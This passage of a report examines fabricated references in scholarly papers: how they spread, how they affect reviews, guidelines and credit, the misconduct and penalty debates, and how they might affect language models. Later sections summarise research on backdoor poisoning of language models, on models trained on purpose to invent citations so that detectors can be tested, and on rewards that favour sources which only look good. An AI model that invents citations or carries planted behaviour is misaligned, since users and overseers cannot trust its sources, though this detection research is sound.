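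Elsevier's phantom reference had more than 500 citations when Harzing counted them in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. A conference template had helped it spread. The Williamson and Piattoeva reference has fewer known citations, but no template is known to have helped it spread.

### Why a fabricated work spreads differently from a misprint

Simkin and Roychowdhury showed that misprints can spread widely when authors copy references without looking at the original. Fabricated references can spread in the same way, but they have no original for a later author to find. An author who looks up a real paper cited with the wrong page number finds it and can cite it correctly, and later authors may then copy the correct version.

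An author who looks for a fabricated work can only drop it or cite a different one. This stops one more paper from repeating the reference, but it leaves no record for others. Google Scholar shows the 43 citations of the Williamson and Piattoeva article, but not how many people searched for it, found nothing and left it out.

Occasionally a reader asks the supposed authors for a copy of a fabricated paper. Inside Higher Ed's *Journal submissions riddled with AI-created fake citations* describes an adjunct professor who wrote to Charles Hodges and Stephanie Moore for a 2023 paper attributed to them, on "instructional presence" in online courses, to share with students. Hodges and Moore had never written it.

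A real paper attracts new readers because of its content. The physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless had more than 4,000 citations, which gave each misprint in a reference to it many chances to spread. Nobody can read a fabricated work, so authors can learn of it only from papers that cite it, records created from those papers, or a language model.

A simple version of the copying model can illustrate how much this matters. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these quantities for fabricated references. Suppose that:

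- m is the average number of later authors who see the false reference in any one paper and want to use it.
- R is the share of those authors who look for the original and drop the reference when they can't find it.

Each paper that lists the fabricated work then leads, on average, to k = m(1 − R) more. If k is below 1, one invented reference will eventually appear in an average of

1 / (1 − k)

papers, including the first. If only one paper in ten prompts another author to consider the reference (m = 0.1), and 20% of those authors look for the original, k is 0.08 and the average is 1.09 papers. The reference hardly spreads, even though most people don't check it. If every paper prompts one author to consider it (m = 1), the average is five papers. If half of those authors check, it falls to two.

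The average fabricated reference would reach 43 citations through copying only if k were about 0.98, which is implausibly high. But people noticed the Williamson and Piattoeva reference because it was exceptional. Suppose k is 0.5, so that the average fabricated reference appears in only two papers. If the number of copies from each paper follows a Poisson distribution, about three in a million fabricated references would reach 43 citations. The Cornell team estimated that nearly 150,000 fabricated references appeared in its four collections in 2025. At that rate, copying could produce one case this large about every two years.

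We can therefore learn very little from one notorious example about how much fabricated references usually spread. A better study would take a random sample of confirmed fabrications from, say, 2024, and count how many other papers cited each one by the end of 2026.

### Copied, or invented more than once?

That count would still need careful interpretation, because authors who list the same nonexistent work haven't necessarily copied it from one another. Copying is usually the best explanation for a shared misprint in a page number, since people seldom make the same unlikely slip independently. But many authors use the same few language models, and a model that produces a nonexistent title for one user may well produce it for another.

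In an early example mentioned by Rao and colleagues, Alkaissi and McFarlane asked ChatGPT in 2023 for references on a medical topic, and none of the five titles it gave existed. When they asked again, it gave the same titles with different years and PMIDs, and the PMIDs belonged to unrelated papers. The test shows that a model can keep the title of a fabricated work while changing its other details, though the model could have reused the titles from its earlier answer if both requests were in one conversation.

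Models also seem to invent some names more often than others. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, describes nonexistent researchers with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen appearing in the academic record. Two authors who cite different nonexistent works by the same nonexistent person may have used similar models, and probably didn't copy from each other.

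Even if a model rarely produces a particular false reference, that reference could become common without anyone copying it from another paper. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model gives the reference in one of every 1,000 answers on school data, and that 50,000 people ask about the subject while writing papers. About 50 of them would receive the same reference, though some would notice the problem.

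Other evidence suggests that exact repetition is unusual. In the controlled test in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, the models rarely reproduced the false reference that a published paper had used, and usually invented a different one. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, references that at least three models produced were nearly always real. However, these tests used a limited set of prompts, and models may repeat the same title much more often on a subject with two well-known authors and a few standard keywords than on other subjects.

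The study of the Williamson and Piattoeva reference included a test in which AI wrote ten essays on data and school governance. Of the essays' references, 9.2% were fabricated, and one of these exactly matched the most common version of the false reference. The match doesn't show whether the AI invented the reference again or, if it could search the web, found it in papers already online.

A third possibility is that authors took the reference from the same source, as they did with the phantom reference in the conference template and the wrong AugMix title on OpenReview. Their entries are then identical even if they didn't copy one another or use a language model.

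Several kinds of data could help to separate these explanations:

| Evidence | If authors copied one another | If models kept inventing the work | If authors used one shared source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page numbers, volume and DOI | Usually the same, with a few new mistakes | Often different, even when the title is the same | Usually the same |
| Connections between the citing papers | Later papers often cite earlier ones or share unusual references with them | No more connections than other papers on the subject | The authors used the same template, website or database |
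| Dates | Each paper follows another that already listed the work | Unconnected papers can list it before any of them is public | The papers follow the appearance of the source |
| New requests to a model without search | The model rarely gives the title | The model gives the title repeatedly | The model rarely gives the title |

None of these is conclusive alone. A model can produce the same page numbers twice, and an author who copies a reference may ask a chatbot to reformat it, which could change the details. The variations in the 137 papers fit repeated invention better than plain copying, but reformatting could have caused some of them. Chat histories and reference manager files would be clearer evidence, if authors were willing to share them.

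A model trained on papers that contain the false reference might have learned it from them, so researchers should test one whose training ended before the reference first appeared. They should turn search off and ask many differently worded questions, each in a new conversation. Developers eventually withdraw old commercial models, but older models with downloadable weights remain available.

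## Effects on evidence reviews, credit and trust

A fabricated reference can do harm even if no other author copies it, but specialists disagree about how much. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of *JAMA* and *JAMA Pediatrics*, want journals to retract any paper that contains one. Topaz, whose team found more than 4,000 fabricated references in biomedical papers, thinks a correction is often enough.

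### Reasons to think the harm is small

Of the 2,810 affected papers in the audit by Topaz's team, 91% had only one or two fabricated references. Papers in the audit average about 51 references, so most of the affected ones still have nearly all their sources. Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of these cases are probably honest mistakes by authors who used AI tools and didn't check the output.

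The damage also depends on what the reference was for. *Did you cite your sources?* (Cohen and Yagel, 2026) describes how each part of a medical paper uses references. The introduction cites earlier work to show why the study was worth doing, the methods section cites sources for questionnaires and statistical techniques, and the discussion compares the findings with other people's. The results section of an ordinary study needs few or no references. A fabricated reference in the introduction to a clinical trial doesn't change what happened to the patients, but a fabricated source for the questionnaire that measured their symptoms is worse because readers can't find out whether the questionnaire works.

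Nobody seems to have counted how many fabricated references are incidental in this way. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the audit "simplistic" partly because it didn't separate references that a paper's conclusions depend on from the rest.

Hosseini also thinks fabricated references are a smaller problem than inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations of real works, which are much harder to detect. The older figures support his view on scale, since serious misquotation in medical papers was about 30 times as common as fabricated references were in 2025.

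Some papers are much worse than the average, however. The 246 papers with three or more fabricated references contain between 18% and 37% of all the fabricated references in the audit (at least 3 × 246 = 738 of the 4,046, and at most 4,046 − 2,564 = 1,482). In the paper about a step in bladder surgery, 18 of the 30 references are fabricated, too many for readers to treat the missing evidence as incidental. The false entries name real urologists and closely fit the paper's narrow subject.

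### Reasons to think it is serious

Topaz told 林 that fabricated references differ in kind from the older errors. A wrong page number or a misreported finding weakens the chain of evidence, but a fabricated reference breaks it because the cited article doesn't exist.

He is right about wrong page numbers, but a major quotation error leaves a claim just as unsupported as a fabricated reference does. For example, a source that never mentions Korsakoff's syndrome can't support a claim about it. Anyone who reads a misquoted source can see that it doesn't support the claim, but someone who searches for a fabricated work and finds nothing may not know whether it is missing from the indexes or was never written.

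That search takes time. In *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Resnik and Hosseini (2026) include wasted resources among the harms but don't estimate how much is wasted. As a very rough estimate, if two readers each spent 20 minutes looking for each of the 147,000 fabricated references that the Cornell team estimated for 2025, they would waste about 98,000 hours in total, or more than 50 years of full-time work. That is a small amount of wasted time for a profession with millions of members.

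A fabricated reference also suggests that nobody checked it, and that other parts of the paper may be unchecked too. According to 404 Media, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, wrote that when there is clear evidence of unchecked AI output, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

arXiv's own data support a weaker conclusion. Its moderators reject papers with fabricated references more often than other papers, so these references do tend to come with other faults, but most of them are in papers that the moderators accept. Topaz's own experience is another reason for caution, because he had checked the references in his commentary and still missed the one his chatbot had added. A fabricated reference is a good reason to examine the rest of a paper closely, but it doesn't show that the data are wrong.

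### Fabricated references in review articles

A review article summarises other people's research, so its references are most of its evidence. According to CIDRAP, Topaz's team found in its audit that the fabrication rate was 57% higher in reviews than in other papers (16.7 versus 10.6 per 10,000 papers).

These figures almost certainly count affected papers, although 林 presents them as numbers of fabricated references. Across all papers, the audit found 16.4 fabricated references and 11.4 affected papers per 10,000. Each overall rate is a weighted average of the rates for reviews and for other papers. Reviews would therefore have to make up about 95% of the papers if the figures counted references, which can't be right, but a believable 13% if they count affected papers. On that reading, one review in 600 had a fabricated reference, compared with one in 940 other papers.

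Topaz gave 林 two possible reasons for the difference. Reviews have longer reference lists, in which a false entry is easier to miss, and authors are especially likely to use AI when they have a lot of literature to summarise. Length alone could explain all of it. If reviews cite on average 57% more works than other papers, which seems likely, then a reference in a review is no more likely to be fabricated than one elsewhere. A doctor who relies on a review still faces the higher risk.

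These figures cover reviews of all kinds. In a systematic review, researchers follow a set method to find every study on a question, and often combine the results in a meta-analysis. They have to obtain each study and extract its results, which they can't do if the study doesn't exist. A fabricated reference is therefore more likely to end up in the background section of a systematic review, or in a looser review where researchers chose sources as they went along.

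### The route to clinical guidelines

Clinical guidelines tell doctors how to treat a condition. According to Fortune (2026), systematic reviews combine the results of trials, and guidelines then cite the reviews. Topaz said fake references "will end up in those guidelines" in an interview for CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*.

That is a prediction, and nobody seems to have identified a guideline whose advice changed because of a fabricated reference. Topaz told 林 that his team didn't follow patients and so can't say how much harm such references have caused. The closest thing to a traced case comes from a statement about the audit by the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the audit's researchers works. After describing the paper with 18 fabricated references, the university adds that some of "these citations" already appear in systematic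 reviews that inform care. It doesn't name the reviews or explain whether the references affected their conclusions.

A guideline panel that looked up a fabricated source would discover the problem, but panels don't always check their sources. In *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines*, Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer searched 20,553 guidelines and found 107 that cited papers retracted more than five years earlier. Of 42 sampled citations made after a retraction, two expressed some doubt about the paper and none mentioned the retraction. A retraction notice normally appears on the paper's page, so the panels had probably not opened that page recently. They may have carried some of the references over from older editions.

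Other researchers have traced unreliable trials from publication to guidelines. In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) started with 1,330 retracted trials and found 847 systematic reviews that had included their data. They recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without the retracted trials. In 8.4% the result changed direction, so a treatment that had seemed better than the alternative now seemed worse, or the reverse. In 16.0% the result gained or lost statistical significance. The retracted trials had seriously distorted 68 of the reviews, and 157 guideline documents used evidence from those 68.

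*Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that reviewers corrected only 5% of systematic reviews after a retraction.

Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers with at least one author from the "Pharmakon Neuroscience Network", a suspected paper mill that sells authorship. Guidelines, patents and policy documents also frequently cite the network's papers.

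However, all of these papers exist, and reviewers could include the retracted trials' results in their calculations. A fabricated reference has no results to include, so it should distort a meta-analysis far less often. It could still affect a guideline by supporting a background claim, such as how common a complication is. The research on retracted trials shows that nobody reliably stops bad evidence before it reaches guidelines, which makes Topaz's prediction plausible. But it doesn't show how often fabricated references reach them.

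### Who gets the credit

Many fabricated references name real scientists. To identify them, the Cornell team behind *LLM hallucinations in the wild* compared the author names in arXiv papers' references with profiles of real authors. The team accepted a match only if the citing paper was close in subject to that person's work. Names in fabricated references were 22.2% less likely to match anyone.

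The people who did match were unusually prominent, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than people named in real references from the same month and field. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names, which the team describes as a relative increase of 7.6%. These figures imply that about 84% of the names were male in the real references and about 91% in the fabricated ones. The team considers the gender difference only suggestive.

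A bias towards prominent people makes sense, because their names appear more often in a language model's training text. But matching invented names to real researchers could exaggerate the bias. Someone who has written 300 papers has probably written one close to almost any topic in the field, so an invented "J. Wang" is more likely to match that person than someone who has written three. This problem should affect real references less, because they have real authors to find.

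Fabricated references probably have little direct effect on anyone's citation count. They are rare, not every database counts them, and a few extra citations make little difference to someone who already has thousands.

Real papers recommended by language models could matter much more than fabricated ones, because there are many more of them and every database counts them. The Cornell team therefore also compared the genuine references in papers that contained fabricated ones with the references in papers from the same month and subfield that had equally long reference lists. The genuine references were also more often to work by productive and highly cited authors.

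This fits the idea that the use of language models shifts credit towards people who already have plenty, but inexperience could also explain it. Researchers whose papers contain fabricated references tend to have published much less than others, and newcomers may cite the famous names in a field because they don't yet know the rest. The team matched the papers by date, subject and length of reference list, but doesn't mention matching them by the researchers' experience in this comparison. A better test would compare papers by the same people before and after they began using language models.

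Even the audit by Topaz's team may have given undeserved credit. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article pointed out that the audit cites one of the papers in which the team found fabricated references. The reader said nobody had cited that paper before.

### Can a fabricated reference be research misconduct?

David Resnik is an ethicist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). He and Hosseini used to think that fabricated references from a language model were poor scholarship but not misconduct. They now argue that some could meet the US government's definition, which covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. To find someone guilty, an institution must show three things:

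- The behaviour departed significantly from accepted practice.
- The researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
- The evidence makes the allegation more likely than not.

The official definition of fabrication is making up data or results. A US government definition of research data covers recorded facts that scientists commonly accept as necessary to validate findings. Most references don't fit this definition because they give credit or background. But in a review or a statistical study of publications, the researcher is studying the cited works themselves. Resnik and Hosseini imagine a systematic review that finds that 5 of 100 articles mention a particular side effect of a drug. If a language model invented those five articles, the researcher has reported made-up data.

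The researcher may not have known that the references were fabricated, so the case depends on recklessness. Since 2024 the US Public Health Service has defined recklessness as indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Resnik and Hosseini argue that everyone now knows that language models invent references, so a researcher who uses one and doesn't check the output is indifferent to that risk.

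They reply to two objections. One is that this stretches the definition beyond what it was meant to cover. They agree that the idea is new, but say that rules have to apply to new technology too. The other is that universities would face a flood of allegations. They answer that only references that serve as data would count, and that they aren't asking anyone to search old papers for culprits.

Resnik and Hosseini's argument works for their example, in which someone also made up what the five articles reported, but it does not extend to every review with a fabricated reference. Citing a nonexistent paper for a sentence of background does not involve inventing findings. The European definition they also quote gives their argument less support, because it describes data as documents "other than scientific publications". If reviews make up 13% of the papers that Topaz's team audited, about 500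 of the 2,810 affected papers are reviews. Even if all of those involved misconduct, the rest, more than four in five of the affected papers, would fall outside the argument, except for a few statistical studies of publications.

Recklessness is also hard to prove. Resnik and Hosseini acknowledge that institutions have found misconduct based on recklessness alone in only a few cases. A researcher who checked the references and missed one, as Topaz did, was careless at worst.

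### Retractions, bans and other penalties

Bauchner and Rivara would retract every paper with fabricated references, whether or not there was misconduct. They argue that authors are responsible for everything in a paper, and that retractions might make others check their references. Resnik and Topaz would retract a paper only if the fabricated references support its main findings.

Automatic retraction would probably make authors more careful, but it could also remove good evidence. If a journal retracts a sound trial over one false reference in the introduction, reviewers may leave the trial's results out of their meta-analyses. Xu, Fan and colleagues found that removing trials most easily changes the results of meta-analyses with few studies. Journals would do less damage by publishing a correction and stating exactly what was false and whether it affects the conclusions.

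Publishers mostly decide case by case how to handle fabricated references. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, told Retraction Watch that the publisher doesn't automatically treat them as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent and is for the author's institution to judge. PLOS is looking into screening the references in all its journals.

arXiv is stricter. In May 2026 Dietterich announced that authors would receive a one-year ban if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they hadn't checked a language model's output. His examples were fabricated references and leftover remarks from a chatbot, such as an offer to revise a summary. After the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept the authors' papers before they can post them on arXiv. One offence is enough, but a moderator has to flag it, a section chair has to confirm the evidence,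 and the authors can appeal. The Next Web called it the first formal penalty of its kind from a major preprint platform. Some authors could hardly believe that arXiv would hold them responsible for their reference lists, according to Cohen and Yagel.

Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it on a large scale. Moderators at arXiv don't routinely check references, and a ban based only on a detection program's flags would include many honest authors. Authors can also avoid the ban by running a reference checker and deleting whatever it flags, without reading anything they cite.

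Funders and universities can also penalize researchers. The NIH has warned that if it discovers improper AI use after awarding a grant, it may refer the case to the Office of Research Integrity, which handles misconduct in federally funded health research. In December 2025 a professor at the University of Hong Kong resigned as associate dean after a scandal over AI-generated references, according to Hong Kong Free Press.

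### The US children's health report

Governments and other organisations often publish reports without outside review, whereas journals have editors and reviewers who might notice a false reference. Retraction Watch reported in late 2025 that a World Bank paper on obesity had at least 14 fake references.

The best-known case is a US government report on why so many American children have chronic illnesses. The Make America Healthy Again Commission, chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published it in May 2025 with more than 500 references. A week later the news organisation NOTUS reported that seven of the cited works didn't seem to exist. One was a paper on teenagers' mental health during the COVID-19 pandemic, supposedly by the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes. She studies that subject but told NOTUS that she hadn't written the paper. The *Washington Post* found that some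 web addresses in the reference list contained a marker from OpenAI's software, which is strong evidence that someone had used ChatGPT to find or format sources.

Seven in 500 is 1.4%, which is higher than the Cornell team's estimate for arXiv but lower than its estimate for SSRN. The report also misdescribed real research. Mariana Figueiro, a sleep researcher, told NOTUS that the report cited her study as evidence about children, although the participants were college students, and named the wrong journal.

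The White House blamed formatting problems and quickly issued a corrected version. Officials said the substance of the report hadn't changed, which may be true, since other research could support the same claims. But if the claims stayed the same after their sources turned out not to exist, those sources can't have been the reason for making them.

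## Effects on models trained on the literature

Language models learn partly from scientific papers, so a later model could learn a false reference from a paper. *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, the Cornell team's audit, warns of a feedback loop in which "tomorrow's models will learn today's hallucinations". Its only source for this is a study of models trained on other models' output, and that study didn't test references.

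Apparently no one has published an experiment that trained a model on papers with fabricated references and measured the effect. Indirect evidence bears on two possible harms. First, a model might learn a particular false title and offer it to users as a real source. This is unlikely for most fabricated references, which appear in only one paper, but quite possible for the few that many papers repeat. Second, a model might learn the general habit of citing sources that don't exist. Models already did this before their training text contained many false references, so published papers are probably not the main cause.

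### How papers get into training data

Developers collect much of their training text from the web, often through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They add collections of books, computer code and papers. The Pile, a public training set from 2020, includes papers from arXiv and PubMed Central. It is older than ChatGPT, but anyone who copied the same two archives today would also copy their fabricated references. Most large developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't count the false references in it.

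Developers then filter the text to remove spam, garbled pages and other poor writing. These filters generally check the quality of the writing, not whether the cited works exist, so a neatly formatted false reference passes. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a large public training set and a program that marks individual words as likely scanning errors. The program could flag a misread letter in a title, but it would probably miss an invented title, which is usually spelled correctly.

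Developers also remove duplicates, usually by comparing whole documents or long passages and keeping one copy. If a paper with a false reference is on arXiv, a journal's website and several sites that copied it, this can reduce the many copies of the reference to one. It doesn't help much when 137 different papers cite the same nonexistent article, as in the Williamson and Piattoeva case, because the papers aren't duplicates.

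Some developers delete reference lists from their training data, as Meta did with the arXiv papers it used to train its first Llama model, released in 2023. This removes a fabricated reference's title, though the author name and date cited in the text would remain.

### Why a model rarely learns a title it has seen once

Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps. A single mention of a title makes the model slightly more likely to produce it, but training on other text can easily undo that effect. When a title appears many times, the small adjustments add up.

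A real paper's title usually appears in several places, whereas a fabricated title usually appears in one reference list and nowhere else.

*Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) uses citation counts as a rough measure of how often a paper's details appear in training text. The more citations a paper had, the more accurately the model gave its details, and beyond about 1,000 citations the model reproduced them almost word for word. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) puts that point at about 1,200 citations and finds that models begin to rely on memory at about 90.

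Very few fabricated references come close to 90 citations. The Williamson and Piattoeva article and Elsevier's phantom reference have passed that number. Even these two have probably had less exposure than real papers cited as often, because real papers also appear in indexes and on publishers' pages.

The thresholds may fall as models grow. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) finds that models recall references better when they are larger and when the topic appears more often in training text. If larger models can learn real papers from fewer mentions, they can probably learn false ones from fewer too.

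Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models and found that they rarely reproduced the fabricated references that published papers had used. This hints that a false title leaves little trace in a model if it appears only once. The evidence is weak, however, because some of the papers may have come out too late for the models to have trained on them.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The closest precedent is "vegetative electron microscopy", a nonsense phrase that entered the literature by accident. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr, 2025) traces it to scans of two papers from the 1950s. The scanning process ignored the gap between columns and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next.

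The phrase appeared again in two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. This was probably a translation error, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that used it. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that Elsevier at first defended the phrase in a 2024 paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction.

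Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. In a test of GPT-3.5, the phrase was 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

Snoswell and colleagues think the models most likely learned it from Common Crawl. That is plausible, but GPT-3 was also much larger than the two older models, so it may have memorised more of its training data.

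This case shows that an unintended error from very few original sources can get past the filters and survive in several generations of models. It doesn't show how readily models use the phrase in new writing, because the test supplied the text around the error, which is a good way to bring out a memorised passage. Asking the models to describe how to examine bacteria under a microscope would have been a harder test.

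A fabricated reference is also harder for a model to learn than this phrase. "Electron microscopy" was already common, so a model had to learn only one odd word in front of it. To reproduce a false reference, it has to learn a whole title, and usually the authors and journal as well.

Once people notice an error like this, articles about it repeat the words many more times. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a filter for the phrase would delete their own explanation along with the faulty papers. The best-known fabricated references have the same problem. News coverage of them could teach a model the false titles, although it could also teach the model that the works don't exist.

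### What deliberate contamination can do

A January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine* by Alber and colleagues simulated an attack that planted medical misinformation in The Pile, a dataset used to train language models. Corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly increased the risk of medical harm, according to a summary by NYU Langone, the New York medical centre where team member Eric Oermann is a neurosurgeon. The usual tests of medical models didn't detect the damage.

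Fabricated references probably make up a smaller share of a general training set than the false material did in the medical experiment. The Cornell team estimated that nearly 147,000 appeared in 2025. If each is about 50 tokens long, they total 7.3 million tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, so a year's worth of these references would be about 0.00005% of a training set that size, one-twentieth of the share in the experiment.

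Fabricated references would make up a much larger share of the training text for a model trained mainly on recent papers. If 0.27% of references are fabricated, as the Cornell team estimated for PubMed Central, and references account for a sixth of a paper's text, then fabricated references make up about 0.045% of the text, 45 times the share in the experiment.

We therefore can't judge the effect on a model from the amount of false text alone. Alber and colleagues concentrated their misinformation on chosen medical topics, whereas fabricated references are scattered over every subject and most are unrelated to one another.

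A study published in October 2025 found that the number of bad documents in a model's training data can matter more than their share of the text. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Oxford planted documents designed to give a model a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that a particular cue sets off. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Davies and Gal, 2025) reports that as few as 250 documents were enough, whatever the size of the model. They worked in models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger model had over 20 times as much training data.

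This result weakens the argument that false references are harmless because models train on so much other text. But the planted documents all reinforced the same behavior, whereas 147,000 different false references don't reinforce any one title. A false reference repeated in hundreds of papers is more like the planted documents, though it takes up only a line or two of each paper. The experiment also tested a response to a cue rather than recall of a title, so 250 documents isn't a threshold for false references.

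### Model collapse

The Cornell team cites *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) for its feedback loop. Shumailov and colleagues call the deterioration of models that learn from earlier models' output "model collapse".

The researchers further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then used it to generate an artificial copy of the whole dataset by giving it each block of 64 tokens and having it predict the next 64. They trained a second model on this copy, used that model to generate another copy for a third, and so on.

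When Shumailov and colleagues kept none of the original text, the later models predicted real Wikipedia text clearly less well and began to write things that the first model would never have produced. For example, the fifth-generation model continued a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers by describing something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance declined only slightly.

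Rare things disappear first. Suppose that one reference in a million is to a certain obscure paper, and that a model with perfectly accurate frequencies writes a million references for its successor to learn from. The chance that none of them is to that paper is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%

If a model is trained only on an earlier model's output, and that output never mentions a particular paper, the new model can't learn that the paper exists. Neither can any later model trained the same way. The main danger here is therefore that models forget real papers, not that they memorise false ones. But a model that has learned fewer real papers on a subject may also invent more false ones.

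### What happens when the real papers stay

The existing scientific literature remains available each time a developer trains a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared two ways of training a series of small language models from scratch on simple children's stories. In one, the stories each model wrote replaced the previous training set, and in the other they were added to it.

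Models got worse with each generation when the researchers replaced the old stories with new ones. When they added the new stories to the old ones instead, the error stayed the same or fell for every model size they tried. The larger training set doesn't explain the difference, because models still got worse when the researchers replaced the old stories with a larger number of new ones.

A simple mathematical model shows why adding helps. Suppose that learning from one generation's output introduces an error of size E. If each new dataset replaces the last, the errors add up, and after n generations the total is nE. If the data accumulate, generation i supplies only about 1/i of the training set, and the error it contributes shrinks to E/i². The total is then at most

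E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) ≈ 1.64E

however many generations follow.

That limit applies to average error, and a model with a low average error can still get rare details wrong. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, keeping the real pictures greatly slowed the decline. But the later models seemed to stop producing details such as glasses, and an obscure paper is a similarly minor detail in the literature.

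Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 studies and found eight different definitions of model collapse. They argue that a catastrophic rise in average error is unlikely under realistic conditions, but expect models to lose some rare material. The definition closest to fabricated references is the appearance of invented data. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no work on how accumulating data affects that kind of collapse, or any other kind that average error doesn't measure. The reassuring results on average error therefore don't rule out the feedback loop for references.

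Researchers also disagree about average error. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) shows mathematically that mixing in real data doesn't generally prevent a decline unless the share of artificial data shrinks towards zero. Its analysis uses simplified models and keeps the total amount of data fixed, so artificial data replace real data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse if the models meet certain mathematical conditions, but that some models collapse even when data accumulate.

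None of these experiments closely resembles the scientific literature. In the language experiments, the models wrote all the new text and nobody checked it. Researchers still choose most references themselves, and fewer than 2% of the references in each of the Cornell team's collections are fabricated. The work on model collapse gives good reason to keep the older literature in training sets, but it is poor evidence that models will learn today's false references.

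### Learning to cite without a source

The second harm doesn't depend on any single title, so the rarity of each false reference doesn't prevent it. All 147,000 could contribute to the same tendency in a model.

A fabricated reference looks to a model in training like a real reference to an obscure paper. Unless the model has learned about the work elsewhere, both teach it only what a reference looks like. It has already learned that from an enormous number of genuine references, so adding three false ones per thousand should make very little difference.

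Models also fabricated references before there were many fabricated ones to learn from. In 2023, GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references, although people had written almost all of its training text before ChatGPT was released. Kalai and colleagues explain how this can happen even if everything in the training text is true.

Newer models have not obviously got worse as false references have spread. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, the five models from 2026 fabricated references less often than the 26 models as a whole. The comparison is rough because the larger group includes some very small models, but it shows no sign of a feedback loop strong enough to outweigh other improvements.

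If false references did teach models that sources don't matter, ordinary quotation errors might teach this more strongly, since they are far more common. A model trained on both a citing paper and its source could in principle learn that the two often disagree. This idea also seems to be untested.

Post-training, when developers teach a model to give useful answers, is a more likely source of fabricated citations. In Naboulsi's experiments, models rarely cited anything before this stage. Naboulsi also points out that a fabricated citation looks as good as a real one to an evaluator who doesn't check it, and that most training pipelines don't include a check because it is expensive. A developer who rewards answers for looking well sourced could therefore encourage fabrication even if every published paper had perfect references. Training a model on another model's answers could have the same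 effect if nobody checked their citations.

Models can learn to invent citations if someone trains them to. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench*, where inventing citations was one of 14 unwanted behaviours they trained into models to test methods of detecting such behaviours. Some models learned from chats that demonstrated the behaviour and others from documents that described it, and both kinds of training worked.

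Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, then trained one of the citation-inventing models to credit works to the wrong authors. When they let only some of the model's adjustable parameters change, it learned to do this more readily than the original model did. Training a model to make one kind of citation error may therefore make a second kind easier to teach. But in both studies the researchers deliberately chose examples to teach the behaviour, whereas almost all the references in a journal archive are real.

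### Cleaning the data and testing the claim

A developer could delete every reference that matches nothing in the indexes. False alarms would matter less than they do at a conference, because nobody is accused of misconduct when a real reference is left out of a training set. But many of the real references deleted would be to obscure works that the indexes lack, and models are already least reliable about those works.

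Correcting the published paper is slower and less certain. A correction changes the journal's page, but not the copies that developers downloaded earlier or the models that have already finished training.

The feedback loop would be fairly simple to test directly. Researchers could train several copies of a small model on sets of papers that differ only in their references. One set would contain only real references. The others would also contain invented references on certain topics, each appearing in 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 papers.

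To measure the first harm, the researchers would then turn search off, ask every copy for sources on those topics, and count how often the invented titles came back. To measure the second, they would ask about topics where they had planted nothing and see whether the copies trained on false references invented more references than the clean copy. They should repeat both measurements after post-training, because it changes how often models cite, and with larger models, which may learn a false reference from fewer repetitions.

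Researchers could test the first harm more cheaply with Elsevier's phantom reference, which is older than ChatGPT. Some developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models, publish their training data. Researchers could count how often the reference's title, "The art of writing a scientific article", appears in that data, then give a model trained on it the authors' names and see whether it supplies the title.

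## Effects on AI systems that search the literature

A model that has never trained on a false reference can still repeat it if a search returns it, and this can happen much sooner than it would through training. In spring 2024, several chatbots described a disease that a Swedish researcher had invented weeks earlier, and a medical journal later published a paper that cited the disease as real. Models that search invent far fewer references than models that don't, but they can give many users the same false work, along with records and citations that seem to confirm it.

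### How a literature search works

A typical system answers a question in six steps:

1. The model turns the user's question into one or more searches.
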